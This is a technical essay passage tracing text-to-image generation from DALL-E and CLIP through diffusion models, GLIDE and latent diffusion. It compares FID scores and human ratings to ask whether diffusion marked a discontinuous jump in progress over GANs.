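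Training a model this large was hard. The parameters alone take up about 24 gigabytes, but each of the team's graphics processors had 16 gigabytes of memory, so the team split the parameters across the eight processors in each machine. To save memory, it also stored most numbers in 16 bits. Some training signals were too small for this format and rounded to zero, so the team had to rescale them separately for each block of the network. Ramesh and colleagues call getting past a billion parameters in 16-bit format the most challenging part of the project.

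The last step is to select from many candidate images. In the evaluation, DALL-E generated 512 candidates for each prompt, and CLIP ranked them by how well they matched the text. FID on MS-COCO improved clearly up to about 32 candidates and only slowly after that.

### How CLIP learned to match images and text

CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, but doesn't generate anything. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a list of numbers, and the score is the similarity between the two lists. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

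CLIP's training uses the same kind of contrastive loss as XMC-GAN, but with much larger batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The program uses the encoders' lists to compute the similarity of every image with every text in the batch. That makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The loss falls as CLIP gets better at picking the right text for each image and the right image for each text. CLIP has to make much finer distinctions than AttnGAN's matching model, which chose among 50 captions.

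Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict each image's caption word for word. It learned slowly, because the text that accompanies a picture can vary widely. A simpler model, which predicted the words without their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Matching whole texts to images instead of predicting words sped up learning by another factor of four.

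CLIP was useful for image generation because its training text covered a wide range of subjects and styles, which let it score a picture against nearly any phrase. A GAN's discriminator is limited to the dataset it was trained on. OpenAI released CLIP's trained weights but kept DALL-E's transformer private.

### What DALL-E's tests showed

Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with DF-GAN on MS-COCO captions. Five raters voted on each pair of images. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic in 90.0% of cases and a better match for the caption in 93.3%, even though DALL-E, unlike DF-GAN, had not trained on MS-COCO.

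But the test favoured DALL-E in two ways. CLIP selected each DALL-E image from 512 candidates, which must have helped with caption match in particular. DF-GAN also wasn't the strongest GAN available when the paper came out. XMC-GAN had appeared a month earlier, and neither team compared it with DALL-E. The 90% therefore measures DALL-E's lead over DF-GAN, and its lead over the best GAN may have been much smaller.

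StackGAN had already won a similarly one-sided comparison. Its 89% against the 2016 GAN corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points, while DALL-E's 90% corresponds to a lead of roughly 190 to 380 points, depending on how independently the five raters voted. The comparison is rough because the raters and images differed, but it provides no evidence that DALL-E's improvement was larger than StackGAN's.

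DALL-E's FID on MS-COCO was at most two points worse than that of the best earlier model in the paper's comparison. The autoencoder loses fine detail, which hurts this score, and DALL-E came out ahead when all the images were slightly blurred. On birds, DALL-E, which was trained on a broad range of images, had an FID nearly 40 points worse than that of the leading model trained only on birds.

DALL-E's main novelty was its range. Without being trained separately for each task, it could draw a tapir made of accordion, a neon sign with a given word on it, or a cat above a sketch of the same cat. But it was unreliable, and often mixed up the properties and roles of the objects in a caption. For a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

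Ramesh and colleagues concluded that scale can improve generalisation, both on datasets the model hasn't trained on and in the range of things one model can do, and suggested that further scaling might be a useful way to make progress. The range of DALL-E's pictures supports this conclusion, since no model could have learned about tapirs, accordions and neon signs from 80,000 everyday photographs. The comparison with DF-GAN is weaker support because DALL-E differed from it in model type, number of parameters, training data and use of CLIP, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from scale. XMC-GAN had also made large gains on MS-COCO without any comparable increase in data.

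### CogView repeats the recipe

Four months after DALL-E's announcement, a Chinese team, mainly from Tsinghua University and the technology company Alibaba, reported a similar system in *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The team had arrived at the idea independently. Like DALL-E, CogView turns an image into tokens and predicts them with a transformer, using the same grid and vocabulary size. The transformer has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 30 million pairs of images and Chinese text.

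The table compares the sizes of these systems and the GANs. The GANs were trained on images from MS-COCO, and their parameter counts come from Tao and colleagues.

| Model | First published | Parameters | Training images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | 230 million | about 80,000 |
| DM-GAN | April 2019 | 46 million | about 80,000 |
| DF-GAN | August 2020 | 19 million | about 80,000 |
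| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 166 million | about 80,000 |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | 12 billion | 250 million |
| CogView | May 2021 | 4 billion | 30 million |

DF-GAN was smaller than AttnGAN, and all four GANs were trained on the same photographs, so there was no steady growth towards DALL-E's scale. The jump in model size and training data from the GANs to DALL-E was therefore far more abrupt than any change in the scores.

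Like OpenAI, Ding and colleagues had trouble training with 16-bit numbers. A standard transformer of this size failed within 1,000 training steps because some values grew too large for the format. For DALL-E, OpenAI had kept the most sensitive values in a more precise format and rescaled the training signals. For CogView, Ding's team instead rearranged the calculations and added normalisation to keep the values small. With these changes, training ran for 144,000 steps on 512 graphics processors and went through the 30 million pairs about 29 times.

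The teams also differed in how much weight they gave to predicting the text during training. DALL-E's training gave it little weight, but in small experiments for CogView, giving it none led to images unrelated to the prompt. Ding and colleagues suspect that learning to predict the text gives the model knowledge that it then uses for the image.

After some extra training, CogView can work in reverse and estimate how likely the prompt is as a caption for each candidate image, so it doesn't need CLIP to choose the best ones. The team reported a better FID than DALL-E's on blurred MS-COCO images and released the weights. CogView's images were somewhat blurry, for the same reason as DALL-E's, and the team trained an additional version to sharpen them.

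### Steering other generators with CLIP

CLIP's release allowed people to build text-to-image systems without training a large generator. LAFITE, a GAN from November 2021, used CLIP to train without captions. CLIP converts a photograph and a suitable caption into similar lists of numbers, so LAFITE adds a little random noise to the photograph's list and uses it in place of the caption's. Its generator, which builds on StyleGAN2, learns to make images from these noisy lists. When a user types a prompt, CLIP's text encoder converts it into a list, from which the generator produces an image in a single pass.

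LAFITE shows that a GAN a small fraction of DALL-E's size could still compete with it. Its zero-shot FID was slightly better than the one GLIDE lists for DALL-E. But LAFITE's knowledge of language came from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so it counts as a small model only if CLIP is excluded.

Hobbyists used CLIP even more directly. In January 2021, within weeks of CLIP's release, Ryan Murdock combined it with BigGAN in a program called The Big Sleep, which needs no further training. The program generates an image from a random input to BigGAN, and CLIP scores how well it matches the prompt. The program then calculates which small change to the input would raise the score, makes that change and generates a new image, usually repeating this hundreds of times.

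The Big Sleep could turn a phrase into a dreamlike picture with recognisable colours, textures and fragments of objects. But BigGAN had been trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog, so it could not easily produce subjects very different from those. The search could also raise CLIP's score without producing a sensible picture, because the score measures how well an image matches the text, not whether its parts fit together.

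In the spring of 2021, Katherine Crowson replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, an autoencoder that represents images as grids of tokens, much like DALL-E's. The resulting program, VQGAN+CLIP, adjusted the grid directly. Because the grid wasn't tied to a list of categories, the program could attempt a much wider range of subjects. It ran in a free online notebook, took minutes per image and soon had many users, who found that adding phrases such as "unreal engine", the name of a video-game graphics program, to a prompt made the pictures look more polished.

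VQGAN+CLIP was good at landscapes, imaginary buildings and the general look of a painter or genre, where viewers don't expect every part to be in a particular place. It was bad at faces, hands, whole animals and anything that depended on number or position. The subject often appeared several times across the picture, probably because CLIP scored many crops of the image and each crop scored higher if it contained the subject. The program could depict a much wider range of subjects than the face GANs, but less realistically.

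By the summer, Crowson and others were using CLIP in the same way to steer a diffusion model that OpenAI had trained on ImageNet.

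## Diffusion models overtake GANs on ImageNet, 2020 to 2022

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) introduced the diffusion model that Crowson and others steered with CLIP. Dhariwal and Nichol tested it on ImageNet, where the user picks one of 1,000 categories for the model to draw instead of writing a prompt. ImageNet is a good place to look for a jump in quality because it has FIDs that can be compared from before and after diffusion models arrived. At 128 by 128 pixels, the new model did only slightly better than a GAN from 2019, and another GAN overtook it nine months later.

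### How a diffusion model works

Training starts by ruining photographs. At each step, the program shrinks the pixel values slightly towards zero and adds a little random noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) x_{t−1} + √β_t ε_t

Here x_{t−1} is the image before step t, ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise and β_t sets how much noise is added. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps and a preset schedule that raised β_t steadily from 0.0001 to 0.02, so this half of the method involves no learning.

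The program doesn't have to go through the steps one at a time, because many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose. It can jump from the photograph x_0 to any step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t is the product of all the values of 1 − β up to step t. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the image at step 500 is about 0.28 times the photograph plus 0.96 times the noise. At step 1,000, the photograph's share is down to about 0.006, so almost nothing but noise remains.

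The network learns to estimate the noise. For each training example, the program picks a photograph, a step number and some noise at random, mixes them with the formula above, and gives the network the result x_t and the step number t. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. One network handles all 1,000 noise levels. Unlike a GAN's generator, it has no opponent that changes during training, so its task stays the same throughout.

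Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise at that pixel is 1.0. At step 500 the noisy value is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1.0 = 1.10. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the squared error is only 0.01, but solving for the original pixel gives (1.10 − 0.96 × 0.9) / 0.28, or about 0.84 instead of 0.5. Removing all the noise at once would work badly because a small error in the noise estimate causes a large error in the picture.

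To generate an image, the program therefore starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, asking the network for a new estimate at every step:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

At step 500, this subtracts about 1% of the estimated noise. Except at the final step, the last term then adds fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t, because many slightly cleaner images could have led to the same x_t and the program has to pick one at random. Large shapes appear early in this process and details appear last. Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024), in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, describe the goal as making the images at each step follow about the same distribution as those at the matching step of the noising process.

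### Why diffusion took five years to catch on

Diffusion models date from *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), in which Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues borrowed the method from statistical physics. They relied on the fact that when each step adds very little Gaussian noise, its reverse is also close to Gaussian. A network therefore only has to learn a mean and a variance for each step, however complicated the images are.

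Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wanted a model that could fit any kind of data and still let them calculate probabilities. Their tests therefore concentrated on likelihood, which measures the probability a model assigns to examples outside its training data. They used simple data: points on a spiral, handwritten digits, tree bark, overlapping circles and the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of a dataset called CIFAR-10. Diffusion beat the best earlier model on the circles, but on the digits it scored 317 bits, slightly below a GAN's 325.

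People who wanted realistic pictures had little reason to switch to diffusion in 2015, since DCGAN was producing recognisable bedrooms that year. Diffusion was also slow, because it needed up to thousands of steps where a GAN needs one. *Learning to Generate Samples from Noise through Infusion Training* (2017) proposed a related method and contrasted its few, larger steps with the very slow noising of the 2015 diffusion method. As late as 2020, Ho and colleagues knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could generate high-quality images.

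Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had meanwhile reached nearly the same method by another route, in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019). Their network estimates the "score", the direction in which to change an image's pixels to make it more probable. Realistic photographs are a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) notes that the estimates are inaccurate where there is no training data. Song and Ermon therefore added noise to the training images, which spread them over more of those arrangements. They trained one network at many noise levels, then generated images by following its estimates from the highest level down to the lowest.

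Ho and colleagues connected the two methods. The score is the negative of the estimated noise divided by √(1 − ᾱ_t), so a network that predicts noise also gives the direction towards more probable images. Their model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 3.17, compared with 25.32 for Song and Ermon's 2019 model and 3.26 for the best GAN in the comparison that, like theirs, didn't use category labels.

Ho and colleagues improved on their own first attempts mostly by simplifying the loss. The likelihood theory gives each noise level a different weight in training. With those weights, the noise-predicting network had an FID of 13.51, no better than the 13.22 of a network that predicted the mean of the next image. Removing the weights lowered the noise-predicting network's FID to 3.17. Ho and colleagues explain that the simpler loss puts less emphasis on removing tiny amounts of noise, which lets the network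 concentrate on harder cases. It also made the likelihood slightly worse. Diffusion models became competitive at making pictures partly because Ho's team stopped optimising likelihood, the measure the 2015 paper had used to judge them.

*Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) credits the new image results with reviving interest in diffusion. But diffusion models had matched GANs only on small images. On LSUN cat images at 256 by 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol measured an FID (lower is better) of 17.1 for Ho's diffusion model and 7.25 for StyleGAN2.

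### BigGAN sets the standard

GANs had improved quickly on ImageNet in 2018. In May, *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced SAGAN, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. This helped most with subjects with definite shapes, such as goldfish and Saint Bernards, and less with textures such as stone walls. SAGAN's FID was 18.65 at 128 by 128 pixels.

BigGAN halved that in four months, mainly through scale. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) started from SAGAN's design and raised the number of images per training batch from 256 to 2,048, which alone cut FID to 12.39. Making the layers 50% wider, which roughly doubled the number of parameters, brought it to 9.54. Several smaller changes took it below 9. A later version of the paper added BigGAN-deep, a network with four times as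 many layers but fewer parameters, which scored 5.7.

BigGAN also popularized truncation, which StyleGAN later used to trade variety for quality. BigGAN redraws any of the generator's random inputs that are too far from zero, and the user can set the limit after training.

Larger GANs were less stable, however. BigGAN's training eventually collapsed, so Brock and colleagues used versions saved from before the collapse. Constraining the discriminator could prevent it, but at the standard strength the constraint lowered the Inception Score by 45%. The discriminator had also memorised its training data. It classified over 98% of the training photographs as real but did no better than chance on new ones.

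On a collection of 292 million photographs, by contrast, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, and larger networks kept improving the results. Some of the instability on ImageNet may therefore have come from too few pictures, so the instability there is weak evidence that GANs could not scale further.

### What Dhariwal and Nichol changed

In February 2021, Nichol and Dhariwal refined Ho's method in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, their model still trailed BigGAN-deep, with an FID of 12.26 against 6.95. They suspected this was because researchers had spent years refining the networks in GANs, and because GANs, unlike diffusion models, could trade variety for quality.

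They changed the network first. Like Ho's team, they used a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of the same size. The table shows how each change affected FID at 128 by 128 pixels after 1.2 million training steps, compared with a baseline of 13.21.

| Change to the network | Effect on FID |
|---|---|
| More layers, each narrower | −0.48 |
| Four attention heads instead of one | −0.82 |
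| Attention at three image sizes instead of one | −0.66 |
| BigGAN's blocks for shrinking and enlarging | −1.21 |
| Rescaled shortcuts | +0.25 |
| Attention heads, attention sizes and BigGAN's blocks together | −3.00 |

The largest gain came from a component borrowed from a GAN. Extra layers also helped, but Dhariwal and Nichol left them out because they slowed training. In a separate test, they compared two ways of giving the network the step number and the category. Using these to scale and shift the network's internal signals, much as DF-GAN did with captions, gave an FID of 13.06, while adding them to the signals gave 15.08.

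The finished network, ADM (for "ablated diffusion model"), matched BigGAN-deep at 128 by 128 pixels. At larger sizes it performed much worse, and it outperformed the GAN only with guidance.

### Classifier guidance

Guidance uses an image classifier to push each denoising step towards the chosen category. Dhariwal and Nichol trained classifiers on noisy images, so that they worked at every stage of generation. At each step, the program draws the next image from

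x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x_t), Σ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model would use without the classifier, and p(y | x_t) is the classifier's probability that the noisy image belongs to category y. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the pixels to raise that probability, and s sets how strongly it shifts the mean. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced this way of shifting the mean and used the same mathematics to fill in a missing patch in an image of bark.

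Guidance at scale s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. Suppose the classifier gives one image a 90% chance of being a corgi and an equally realistic one 60%. At s = 1, guidance makes the first 1.5 times as likely as the second. At s = 10, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Strong guidance therefore produces typical, easily recognised corgis and few unusual ones.

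The best guidance strength depended on whether the diffusion model itself was trained with category labels. Without labels, ADM had an FID of 26.21 at 256 by 256 pixels, which strong guidance (s = 10) reduced to 12.00. With labels, the FID was 10.94 without guidance, 4.59 at s = 1 and 9.11 at s = 10. Too much guidance makes FID worse because the images lose variety.

Dhariwal and Nichol also tried generating images in two stages, with one diffusion model making a small image and a second enlarging it. They got their best FIDs at the larger sizes by guiding only the first stage. The table compares these FIDs with those they measured for BigGAN-deep.

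| Image size | BigGAN-deep | ADM | ADM with guidance | ADM with guidance and upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | – |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

The diffusion images were also more varied. Dhariwal and Nichol estimated recall, the share of real photographs that resemble something the model can produce. At 128 by 128 pixels, it was 0.59 for guided ADM and 0.35 for BigGAN-deep. ADM produced close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench without someone holding it, which were all missing from the GAN's samples. ADM was slower, normally taking 250 steps to generate an image, but with 25 it still about matched BigGAN-deep's FID at 128 and 512 pixels and beat it at 256.

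### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance needs an extra network and a fixed list of categories. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed both requirements. During training, they hid the category from the diffusion model for a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with and without it. Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked better than 50%. When generating an image, the program makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

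ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(x_t, c) − w ε_θ(x_t)

Here c is the category and w is the guidance strength. Suppose the network estimates the noise at one pixel as 0.50 when given the category "malamute" and as 0.40 when given no category. With w = 0, the program uses 0.50. With w = 0.3, it uses 1.3 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.53, and with w = 3 it uses 0.80. Since the program subtracts the estimated noise, a larger w moves the pixel further in the direction set by the category.

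At 128 by 128 pixels, FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at w = 0.3 and 21.53 at w = 4. Over the same range, the Inception Score, which doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a category, rose from 82 to 421. Strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours. The method needs two network estimates at every step, and with half as many steps to offset this, its FID was 3.04, no better than ADM's. Its main advantage is that the condition c can be anything the network can take as input, including a sentence. GLIDE used it with text in December 2021.

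Ho and Salimans also wanted to remove the classifier because some of ADM's improvement might have been only in its scores. Small changes to an image can make a classifier very confident about it without making the picture any better. Classifier guidance changes images to increase a classifier's confidence, and both FID and the Inception Score are computed with a classifier. Ho and Salimans noted that GANs raise a similar question, because a generator also learns from the gradients of a network that evaluates its images.

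Their own results show that guidance can improve these scores without a classifier's gradients, but not how much the classifier had made ADM look better than it was. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) provide more direct evidence in *StyleGAN-XL*. They recalculated the distance using an Inception network with random weights, which had never learned to classify anything. At 128 by 128 pixels, guidance improved ADM's score on this measure from 13.29 to 3.80, an even larger proportional gain than on ordinary FID. But a variant of FID that accounts for where things are in the image stayed at 5.09. So the improvement was probably real, though it didn't extend to every aspect of the pictures.

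### A GAN takes the lead again

StyleGAN had done badly on ImageNet, and many researchers suspected that its design was too restrictive for varied images. Sauer and colleagues blamed the training method instead. StyleGAN3, then the latest version, had an FID of 53.57 at 128 by 128 pixels after a short training run. They cut this to 22.98 by reducing the number of random inputs from 512 to 64 and giving the discriminators features from a pretrained image-recognition network rather than raw pixels. Adding a second recognition network of a different type was the next largest improvement, from 19.51 to 12.43. They also brought back progressive growing and adapted classifier guidance for use during training.

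With full training, StyleGAN-XL reached FIDs of 1.81, 2.30 and 2.41 at 128, 256 and 512 pixels, better than ADM at every size. Its recall was slightly lower than guided ADM's at 128 pixels and about equal at the larger sizes. At 512 pixels, it matched ADM's best score with 400 days of training on one graphics processor, compared with 1,914 for ADM, although this comparison excludes the time needed to train the recognition networks.

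Those networks had been trained to classify ImageNet images, as had the one FID uses, so FID may favour StyleGAN-XL. Sauer and colleagues introduced their random-network measure to check for this, and StyleGAN-XL beat guided ADM on it too, scoring 1.82 against ADM's 3.80 at 128 pixels. Evidently, GANs could still compete on varied images in 2022, at least when the user chose from a list of categories.

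### How many years the step was worth

The longest series of comparable scores is at 128 by 128 pixels. It includes LOGAN, a DeepMind GAN that built on BigGAN-deep, and Google's cascaded diffusion. Cascaded diffusion generates a small image and enlarges it with further diffusion models, all without a classifier.

| Model | Type | Date | FID at 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | GAN | May 2018 | 18.65 |
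| BigGAN | GAN | September 2018 | 8.7 |
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | early 2019 | 5.7 |
| LOGAN | GAN | December 2019 | 3.36 |
| ADM with guidance | Diffusion | May 2021 | 2.97 |
| Cascaded diffusion | Diffusion | mid-2021 | 3.52 |
| Classifier-free guidance | Diffusion | 2021–2022 | 2.43 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | February 2022 | 1.81 |

In the 19 months from SAGAN to LOGAN, FID fell by 15.29 points, or about 9.7 a year. ADM improved on LOGAN by 0.39 points, about two weeks of progress at that rate. The improvement equals about six weeks of progress if FID falls by the same percentage each year, and about three months if its reciprocal rises by the same amount each year. ADM came 17 months after LOGAN, so by AI Impacts' method it was more than a year behind the earlier trend.

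ADM's lead over LOGAN was also close to the measurement error. Dhariwal and Nichol took LOGAN's score from its paper because they had no public model to test. When they re-measured BigGAN-deep, they got 6.02 instead of the published 5.7, a difference almost as large as ADM's lead. There is no jump even if LOGAN is left out, since ADM's improvement on BigGAN-deep equaled two to five months of earlier progress and took more than two years.

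The earlier trend was hard to keep up because most of the improvement came in a few months of 2018, when researchers first trained very large GANs on ImageNet. If FID had kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have been about 0.7 by May 2021, far below any score in the table. ADM could therefore fall short of that trend and still be more than a minor advance.

The calculation is rough at the larger sizes because the earlier trend in these comparisons can be drawn only from the scores of BigGAN and BigGAN-deep, about five months apart. At 256 by 256 pixels, ADM's best score represented at most a year of progress at the earlier rate, again over more than two years. At 512 by 512, its best score was ahead of the trend by about four months if FID falls linearly and 16 months if it falls by a constant percentage. But that trend depends on a difference of 0.6 points between two models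 from the same team. With each GAN at its best truncation setting, the scores were 7.6 and 7.7, so there was no earlier progress to extrapolate.

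## GLIDE and latent diffusion, December 2021

The diffusion models that beat GANs on ImageNet could generate images only from a fixed list of categories. In December 2021, two papers posted within days of each other applied diffusion to written prompts, and together they contained most of the methods behind the famous systems of 2022. OpenAI's GLIDE produced much better images than DALL-E with the same training data and about the same amount of computation. Latent diffusion, from LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, reduced the computation diffusion needed by running it on a compressed version of the image.

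### How GLIDE turns a caption into an image

GLIDE uses two diffusion models. The first, with 3.5 billion parameters, makes a 64-by-64-pixel image from noise, and the second, with 1.5 billion, enlarges it to 256 by 256. Both use the ADM design that had beaten BigGAN-deep. Nichol and colleagues widened ADM's network to give the first model's image part 2.3 billion parameters. The model's other 1.2 billion are in a text encoder, a transformer that turns each token of the caption into a list of numbers.

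The caption enters the image network in two places. The list for the last token replaces ADM's category label, so it acts as a summary of the whole caption. The lists for all the tokens go into the attention layers. In ADM, these layers let each region of the image draw information from other regions, weighted by relevance. GLIDE lets each region draw on the caption's tokens as well, so a region becoming a party hat can draw directly on the word "purple". AttnGAN had linked words to regions in a similar way four years earlier.

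The main model trained for 2.5 million steps on batches of 2,048 images, or about 20 passes through DALL-E's 250 million image-text pairs. Training was stable with 16-bit numbers and standard rescaling, whereas DALL-E had needed a special method. Nichol and colleagues then trained the model a little longer with 20% of the captions blanked out, so that it could also estimate the noise without a prompt, as classifier-free guidance requires.

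The second model receives the caption, the small image stretched to full size, and the noisy image it is cleaning. It takes only 27 steps, 20 of them in the last two-fifths of the process, when little noise remains. Generating one image took 15 seconds on an A100, one of Nvidia's fastest processors at the time.

GLIDE could also edit pictures. The team erased random regions of training images and trained the model to fill them in from the caption and the surroundings. A user could start with "a cozy living room", mark an area of the wall and ask for a painting of a corgi, then add a coffee table and a vase of flowers. Working in steps helped with complicated scenes, which GLIDE often got wrong in a single attempt. GLIDE also failed on some very unusual requests, such as a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels.

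### CLIP guidance against classifier-free guidance

Nichol and colleagues tried two ways of pushing GLIDE harder towards the prompt. CLIP guidance is classifier guidance with CLIP in place of the classifier. At each step, it shifts the mean of the next image:

μ̂ = μ + s Σ ∇(f(x_t) · g(c))

Here f(x_t) and g(c) are the lists of numbers that CLIP's two encoders produce for the noisy image and the caption, and their product is high when the image matches the caption. The other symbols mean the same as in classifier guidance. Crowson's programs used the public version of CLIP, which had not been trained on noisy images and needed tricks to give recognisable results. GLIDE used new CLIP models trained on noisy images and produced pictures at least as good without the tricks.

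The alternative was classifier-free guidance, using the caption instead of a category. Its strength s equals 1 + w, where w is the guidance weight in Ho and Salimans's formula, so s = 1 means no guidance.

Automatic scores conflicted on which guidance method was better. Classifier-free guidance offered the better trade-off between FID and the Inception Score, but CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more for a given FID. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing images that CLIP wrongly scored highly, rather than images that fitted their captions. They therefore had human raters judge the images, with each method set to the strength that raters had liked best in an earlier round. The table gives the resulting Elo scores.

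| Raters judged | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Caption match | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

Classifier-free guidance beat CLIP guidance by 156 points for photorealism and 82 for caption match, which correspond to win rates of about 71% and 62%. CLIP guidance beat no guidance by 136 points for caption match but by only 15 for photorealism, a win rate of 52%. Classifier-free guidance improved both, and in a separate test it raised the ratings more than making the model ten times larger did.

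Human raters preferred images made with a guidance scale of s = 3, while FID was best (lowest) at s = 1.5. GLIDE's zero-shot FID of 12.24 comes from the weaker setting, so it wasn't measured on the images that won the human comparisons.

### GLIDE against DALL-E

Comparing GLIDE with DALL-E is unusually informative because OpenAI built both systems and trained them on the same dataset with roughly the same total computation. GLIDE was also smaller, with 5 billion parameters, including the model that enlarges its images, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion.

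The table shows how often raters preferred GLIDE to DALL-E, with ties counted as half a win. In some tests, DALL-E generated many images and CLIP selected the best, while GLIDE always generated only one. At a temperature of 1.0, DALL-E samples tokens according to the transformer's exact probabilities, and at 0.85 it favours the likelier tokens more strongly.

| DALL-E's images | GLIDE's images | Temperature | Photorealism | Caption match |
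|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not selected | Unchanged | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
| Not selected | Unchanged | 0.85 | 84% | 80% |
| Selected by CLIP | Unchanged | 1.0 | 89% | 71% |
| Selected by CLIP | Unchanged | 0.85 | 87% | 69% |
| Selected by CLIP | Blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 63% |
| Selected by CLIP | Blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 61% |

GLIDE won every test. At a temperature of 0.85, raters preferred it to the DALL-E images selected by CLIP 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for caption match, equivalent to leads of about 330 and 139 Elo points. CLIP's selection made DALL-E's images fit their captions noticeably better but did little or nothing for their realism.

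DALL-E's images looked worse than GLIDE's partly because DALL-E's autoencoder loses fine texture. To remove this difference, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's images through the same autoencoder, which converted them to tokens and back to pixels, so that both sets lacked the same fine detail. Raters could still prefer GLIDE for qualities that survive the compression, such as the shapes of objects, their arrangement and the overall lighting.

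With GLIDE's images blurred this way, its win rate at 0.85 fell to 66% for photorealism and 61% for caption match. Its lead in photorealism dropped from about 330 points to 115, which suggests that fine detail accounted for roughly two-thirds of the original lead. This may be an overestimate, because raters shown two blurry pictures are probably more likely to call a tie, and ties pull the win rate towards 50%. The remaining lead shows that GLIDE also composed its pictures better.

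Guidance must explain some of GLIDE's lead too, since DALL-E didn't use it. Guided GLIDE was rated 171 points higher than unguided GLIDE for photorealism and 217 points higher for caption match. Its leads over unselected DALL-E images sampled at a temperature of 1.0 were about 402 and 275 points. If these ratings can be subtracted, unguided GLIDE would have beaten DALL-E about 79% of the time for photorealism but only 58% for caption match. On this rough estimate, guidance accounted for most of the improvement in caption match, while other changes accounted for most of the improvement in photorealism.

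The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from diffusion itself, the new autoencoder-free design, or the better ways of conditioning on text. It does show that a large gain was possible within a year without more data or training computation. GLIDE's 330-point lead in photorealism was large but not unprecedented, since StackGAN led the first caption GAN by about as much in 2016.

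### Diffusion in a compressed space

GLIDE avoided the computation needed to work at full size by making a small picture first. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) used compression instead. They argued that most of the information in a digital image is detail that people can't perceive. A diffusion model that works on pixels must still process all of it at every step, both in training and when generating images.

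Like DALL-E, their system starts with an autoencoder, but this one compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, instead of tokens. A diffusion model then learns to remove noise from latents instead of pixels. The loss is the same as in ordinary diffusion, with the latent z in place of the image x:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here z_t is the latent at noise level t, y is the prompt and τ is the text encoder. To generate a picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise, removes the noise step by step, and runs the decoder once at the end. Many diffusion models can use the same autoencoder, so it has to be trained only once.

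An autoencoder that shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position turns a 512-by-512 colour picture from 786,432 values (512 × 512 × 3) into 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4), 48 times fewer. It reduces a 256-by-256 picture from 196,608 values to 4,096. To produce a picture of that size, GLIDE's main model handles 12,288 values, and its second model then handles all 196,608.

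The autoencoder must keep enough detail for the decoded picture to look right. Comparing pixels alone tends to give blurry results, because a blur keeps the error low when the exact texture is unknown. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained theirs with two losses that go beyond comparing pixels. One compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. The other comes from a discriminator that tries to tell reconstructed patches from real ones, so latent diffusion still uses part of the GAN method.

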